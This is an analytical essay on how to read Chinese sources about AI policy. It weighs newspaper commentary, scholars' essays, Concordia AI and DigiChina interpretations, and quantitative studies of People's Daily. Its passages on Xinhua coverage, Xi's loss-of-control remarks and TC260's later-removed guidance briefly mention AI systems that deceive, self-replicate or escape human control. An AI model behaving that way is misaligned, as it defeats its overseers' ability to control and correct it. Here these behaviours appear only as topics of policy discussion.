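The author makes many other points without crediting them to the *Opinions*. The author argues that models are risky because nobody can fully interpret their decisions, attackers can fool them and they produce convincing falsehoods. The author also says developers should use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to embed "core socialist values" and traditional Chinese culture in their models. The author sees the risks as only a stage in AI's development and expects better alignment and explainability to deal with them. An analyst should treat these points as the author's own unless they appear in the State Council's text.

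The advice on reinforcement learning is the easiest to misreport. A foreign writer could report it as "China plans to train socialist values into its AI". The aim has official backing, since TC260 already treats text that violates those values as a risk. But as far as the article shows, the training method is one author's recommendation.

Several of the author's proposals are about using AI to govern, although the phrase "multi-party co-governance" suggests that officials, companies and the public would share the work of controlling AI. The proposals include intelligent platforms for reviewing online content, AI-assisted disaster response and a public safety system that covers people, robots and "digital humans". The author also says that the *Opinions* include plans for "AI applications in security governance". The State Council may therefore have been thinking at least as much about governing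 with AI as about governing AI, and a reader who saw only the article's title would miss this.

### Reading articles that carry no authority

Most of what Science and Technology Daily prints falls into the lowest grade, but it is still useful. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, said in the 2017 guide that early non-authoritative commentary shows what domestic pressure the government may be under, and that the government is allowing this pressure to exist. Such pieces also show "the bounds of acceptable policy debate", and if a story later disappears, its author went beyond them.

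Weiss studies nationalism and foreign policy, so the argument about pressure probably applies less well to a newspaper that covers laboratories and research budgets. The argument about limits applies better, because the 2018 series shows that an official newspaper could admit to technological weaknesses at the time, whether or not any minister agreed with the list. Weiss also thought that observers neglected the overall pattern of coverage, which can show what the authorities want the public to notice. An analyst has to search months of issues to see that pattern.

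The writings of scholars inside the system are harder to interpret. The Center for Strategic Translation asked a panel in Washington what they reveal, and its members gave different answers. Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research compared party language to scripture and establishment intellectuals to priests who interpret it. Many of these intellectuals work at research centres attached to ministries or party bodies, so they know how to read vague official phrases and can add detail to them. The moderator, Tanner Greer, objected that an American scholar's article on China doesn't show what the president is doing. Rolland replied that the aim was to learn what the debate was about, and that even an obscure scholar in Chengdu could help with that, whether or not Xi was listening.

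David Ownby, a historian who translates Chinese intellectuals, saw little connection between most of them and policy. His example was Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University. In July 2021, the day after the party's centenary, Yao published an article arguing that China should adapt Marxism through Confucianism. For weeks the party had been talking about adapting Marxism to China, but not about Confucianism, and Ownby took the article as resistance "of some sort". An analyst who assumed that Yao, as a prominent economist at a leading think tank, was explaining the party line would have misread the article.

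Rolland and Ownby disagree partly because they read different writers. Rolland looks for people who explain official ideas such as the Belt and Road, while Ownby follows writers who rarely mention Xi at all. The "co-governance" article plainly explains official ideas, as Rolland's priests do. A physicist who complains in the same newspaper about research funding may be closer to Ownby's intellectuals, though the physicist wants something from the ministry.

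The same person can write in both ways. Ownby had translated several elegant essays on foreign policy by Yuan Peng, a specialist on the United States and a senior official. But when Yuan wrote about national security as the head of an institute, Ownby found his writing almost incomprehensible. So an analyst needs to know both who the author is and in what capacity they are writing. For an article in Science and Technology Daily, that means checking whether the paper lists the author's official post or only a university.

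Jude Blanchette, then at CSIS, warned the panel against reading any one text in isolation, which he compared to a Martian judging American politics from a single minute of Tucker Carlson's television show. Rolland starts with 50 to 100 papers and looks for the themes and terms they share. Few subjects in Science and Technology Daily have that many articles in English translation, so using this method on the newspaper requires reading it in Chinese.

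## Drawing conclusions about policy and checking them

An analyst who knows whose view an article expresses still has to judge what it shows about policy, and that judgment may turn out to be wrong. Concordia AI and DigiChina have published enough interpretations of Chinese AI policy for readers to check some of them against what happened next. Almost all of these are about official documents, speeches and other media rather than Science and Technology Daily.

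### Concordia AI's categories

Concordia AI's newsletter separates "Background" from "Implications", so a reader can accept the facts and reject the interpretation. *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) covers an essay on AI and cyberattacks by Wang Ying, an official at Xi'an's state secrets bureau. Under "Implications", Concordia AI called the essay one of the clearest public statements on the subject by a Chinese official, but added that a local official's remarks were only "a limited signal" of what the cybersecurity establishment thinks.

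The longer reports also sort evidence by type. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) has separate sections for binding regulations, ethics reviews, voluntary standards and local policies, and separate chapters for company practice and expert views. In *AI Policy in China* (2024), a talk based on that report, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI arranged the government's measures from "harder" to "softer". To judge leaders' thinking, Ng gave the most weight to documents from party plenums, the meetings that set the country's overall direction. In July 2024 a plenum called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, but left open how officials would build them. The binding regulations are far more specific, but have so far mostly dealt with social stability and data security. Because the most authoritative texts are often the vaguest, an analyst needs to read both kinds.

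Concordia AI is somewhat skeptical of companies' claims about themselves. A senior executive at Ant Group, a financial technology company, said that nearly 20 percent of its technical staff for large models worked on ethics. Concordia AI called this hard to verify, but found partial support for it in Ant employees' lead role in writing an international standard on testing language models. DeepSeek wrote that its ultimate aim was alignment with human values, but its paper on the DeepSeek-V2 model included no results from safety benchmarks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judges companies by whether they kept such promises, which is a better test than how many signed.

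Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, draws on conferences, international dialogues, state media and one government think tank for expert opinion. Concordia AI chose these sources for their prominence and influence on policy. It says it concentrated on experts who had expressed concern about the most advanced AI, while acknowledging that others disagreed. The review is therefore good evidence that such concern exists in China, but not of how common it is.

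The review mentions two state media outlets. Xinhua ran an article in July 2024 on AI agents escaping human control, and People's Daily printed three expert essays on AI oversight that November. Neither the review nor the 2024 report mentions Science and Technology Daily in its main text.

### The science minister's essay

Concordia AI used another publication even for the science minister's views on AI. Its *AI Safety in China #14* led with an essay by Yin Hejun in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Yin may have wanted to reach the officials who regulate AI, though that is a guess. Someone who followed the ministry only through *Science and Technology Daily*, its own newspaper, could easily have missed the essay.

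Yin called AI the "largest variable" in the reshaping of national competitiveness and wrote that "development is the greatest security", but also wanted "equal emphasis on development and governance" and supported AI ethics and international cooperation. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI cites the essay under a heading which states that "China" does not see AI capabilities and safety as a trade-off. One minister's essay is weak evidence for such a broad claim, particularly as MOST does not lead on AI regulation. Concordia AI also cites stronger evidence, which is that regulators softened the 2023 rules on generative AI after companies objected to the first draft.

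### The missing AI law

In June 2023 the State Council announced plans for a national AI law. Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both mentioned a draft it was preparing for the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The 2025 plan left out the draft and referred only to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI", and the legislature's own plan was just as vague. The obvious conclusion was that the government had lost interest.

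Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued otherwise in essays in People's Daily and Legal Daily. Zhang wrote that legislative plans are flexible and that the new wording pointed to a wider strategy. Lawmakers would first add AI provisions to laws they were already revising, such as the road traffic law, and pass "small, fast, and targeted" regulations, with a comprehensive law to follow eventually. Concordia AI largely agreed and concluded that the law was still on the agenda but not urgent.

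Zhang's signed essays had no official authority, even in People's Daily. Zhang had also led one of the two main expert drafts of the law, and so had a reason to say that the project was alive. But Ng had already reported in October 2024 that a senior official of the legislature preferred to use existing rules flexibly and run local trials rather than pass national legislation immediately. Readers who remembered this evidence for a gradual approach would have been less surprised by the 2025 plan.

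Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that the legislature put provisions on AI into a revised Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. This was the first step Zhang had described. It doesn't settle whether Zhang was right about the last step, because a government that had quietly shelved the AI law might also have added these provisions. A year later, *AI Safety in China* was still covering drafts by experts.

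Zhang did not speak for all Chinese legal scholars. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the other main draft, called the existing rules fragmented and weak. Zhou wanted a comprehensive law quickly, and thought the State Council should later gain the power to suspend development of especially dangerous systems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* adds that Zhou admitted there was no consensus among lawyers. An analyst who had read only the essays in People's Daily and Legal Daily might have concluded that legal scholars agreed on the gradual approach.

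### Alarmed experts and quiet officials

The same issue of the newsletter covers an event at which experts and officials gave very different impressions. This was the World Internet Conference, China's most prominent meeting on internet governance, which the Cyberspace Administration organises. In November 2025 a programme of the conference's expert committee on AI published a report warning that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and about 40 experts contributed. They proposed a system under the United Nations for early warning and emergency response, which could include halting the use of a dangerous model.

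Concordia AI then checked the official readouts, the summaries organisers issue after a session. The readouts for the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, not political leaders, were driving the discussion of extreme risks, but that the report might influence the regulator because of its ties to the conference.

This careful reading has held up fairly well. In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about loss of control over AI. That September, Concordia AI ran the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", presumably referring to the Cyberspace Administration. The experts' concerns had reached officials within a year, although nothing shows that the conference report was the reason. Although officials were silent in 2025, the report was an early sign of their later concern. It would still have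 been wrong to call it Chinese policy at the time.

### Five readings of one speech

Concordia AI usually gives one interpretation of each text, while DigiChina's forums collect several, so readers can see where specialists disagree. For DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, five specialists wrote separate comments on the event and Xi's keynote speech.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS compared Xi's vocabulary with earlier official language. Chinese leaders have long wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The new term was "loss of control" (失控), which Xi was not known to have used before about AI specifically. Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati thought this might show concern about flaws in model design, but did not think it was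 clear that China's leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want.

Arcesati also used official media to interpret the speech. The day before, the party's main theory journal had published an essay that, taken at face value, suggested a wider idea of human control that included preserving human judgement and power. This is a sensible use of official commentary, because the essay helps explain an ambiguous phrase in a more authoritative text and Arcesati doesn't treat it as proof of what Xi meant.

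Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group drew a firmer conclusion from the same phrase about risks, mainly because of its position in the speech. Leaders used to mention AI safety near the end of their remarks or in a list of other topics, but Xi now gave it a prominent place, and had discussed it at greater length than usual at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" and suggested that China wanted credibility abroad now that its models were approaching the best in the world. Lu left open whether action would follow.

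The other three focused less on Xi's views on extreme risks. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected tighter regulation and more testing before release, but thought China was not ready to give up open-source AI. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thought Xi's remarks on cultural diversity were aimed at developing countries, and doubted that China would put that principle above its own political preferences. Samm Sacks of New America went to the smaller sessions, where participants discussed practical questions such as whether humanoid robots should have identity numbers.

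Schaefer's prediction about open source looks right so far. When China introduced export controls on AI in October 2026, Concordia AI wrote in its headline that they were "not the end of open weight" models. The disagreement between Lu and Arcesati is harder to settle. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that regulators were still focused on content rather than catastrophic risk, which supports Arcesati's caution. Arcesati proposed watching whether technical safety research speeds up or the state simply tightens its control over the industry.

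That kind of follow-up matters for any study based on official plans. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference list*, recommend MERICS's 2023 study of China's innovation system, *Controlling the innovation chain*, as less abstract than a later series on the same reforms. They warn that neither work details the government's difficulties in carrying out the reforms.

### Counting articles

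Close reading depends on the judgement of whoever chooses the texts. Counting can cover every article in a newspaper, but researchers still have to decide what to count and what the total means. The largest studies use People's Daily, not Science and Technology Daily.

*China's Domestic Politics and Editorial Control over Foreign News Coverage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses over a million articles from 1993 to 2022. It lists names for each of 62 countries, including the capital and head of state, and attributes an article to a country if the article contains at least two of that country's names. Annual foreign coverage fell from more than 14,000 articles to fewer than 7,000 after 2013, even though China was becoming more active abroad.

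To explain this, they used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely. It estimated how coverage of a country changed under different leaders after allowing for trade, state visits, military disputes and other influences. Because the model works with logarithms, the coefficient of −0.8546 for Xi's period multiplies the expected number of articles by e^(−0.8546), or about 0.43. Xi's first term therefore had about 57 percent less foreign coverage than Jiang Zemin's first term, other things being equal. Leaders' second terms had about 23 percent less than their first terms (a coefficient of −0.2606), and Xi's second term showed a further drop.

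Li and colleagues think that leaders gain more control over the paper as they consolidate power, and that the leaders' statements on foreign affairs then displace ordinary foreign news. They say that less coverage does not mean foreign policy matters less. Their explanation is plausible, but the data cover only three leaders and six terms. Anything else that changed at the paper after 2013 could be mistaken for an effect of Xi, even with 62 countries in the data.

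Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, tried to predict policy from the People's Daily. They used 1.9 million articles published since 1946, about 12 percent of them on the front page. Their algorithm learns from five years of articles which kinds reach the front page, then sorts newer articles in the same way. If it does much worse or much better than before, the editors' priorities have probably changed, and their Policy Change Index rises.

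The index rose around the start of the Great Leap Forward in 1958, the Cultural Revolution in 1966 and the economic reforms of 1978, often months in advance. But Chan and Zhong already knew about these events when they built it, so predicting future events is a harder test. *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* (Zhong 2024), written by one of the index's inventors, describes a single successful prediction. The index suggested that China would make no substantial concessions in trade talks with the United States, and the talks collapsed two weeks later.

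Chan and Zhong also acknowledge that the index can react to changes that have nothing to do with policy, and can miss policies that the government keeps quiet. The index doesn't identify the policy, so someone still has to read the unusual articles. The method relies on party leaders' close control of People's Daily, so it would be riskier to use on a ministry's paper. An algorithm might well have mistaken Science and Technology Daily's chokepoint series, which ran mostly on the front page, for a sign of a coming policy change, when it was an editor's initiative.

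### Errors of inference

Analysts often mistake an expert's opinion for the leadership's. Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist, briefed Xi on AI in 2018 and warned in two party newspapers in late 2023 that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. The briefing and articles don't show that Xi shared this fear, and Concordia AI correctly put the articles under expert views. MIRI, an American institute that works on extreme risks from AI, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which lists statements by the government and by "prominent figures" together. The list is useful for finding quotations, but readers have to sort them by speaker before drawing conclusions about policy.

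But experts do sometimes influence policy. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), looked for when Gao's kind of concern entered official documents. The first hint was a set of ethical norms that MOST's expert committee on AI governance issued in September 2021. Such a document is better evidence of influence than an expert's fame or access to leaders.

Omissions from policy documents are also easy to misread. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government discussed the risks of combining AI with chemicals, but not with biological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI pointed out that China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety and may have wanted to publicise it. Chinese government bodies had mentioned the biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

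A deletion is more informative, because somebody had to make it. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 told AI companies to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception and self-replication. TC260 was still turning this document into a national standard, though Concordia AI's 2024 report called it a finished one. The Concordia AI newsletter later reported that the passage was missing from both the draft standard and the final version of April 2025. TC260 probably wasn't ready to make companies test for these risks. It was still interested in them, since its separate safety framework of September 2024 covers similar ones.

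Searching only for safety language produces a different mistake. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* announced a focus on extreme risks, so someone who reads only the newsletter will see more about those risks than Chinese officials do. The government's main annual report in 2024 included a new programme for applying AI across the economy, which a search for "safety" could easily miss. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that looking for common ground on safety can also obscure the party's political goals for AI. An analyst should therefore search for terms about growth, competition and censorship as well as *anquan*.

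Sentences that begin "China wants" deserve particular suspicion. Wagner and colleagues note that even the party-state is made up of bodies and people with their own aims. In November 2025 the experts at the World Internet Conference warned of risks to human survival, while a think tank under the industry ministry rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A journalist who found only one of these reports could have written that China was, or was not, alarmed about AI.
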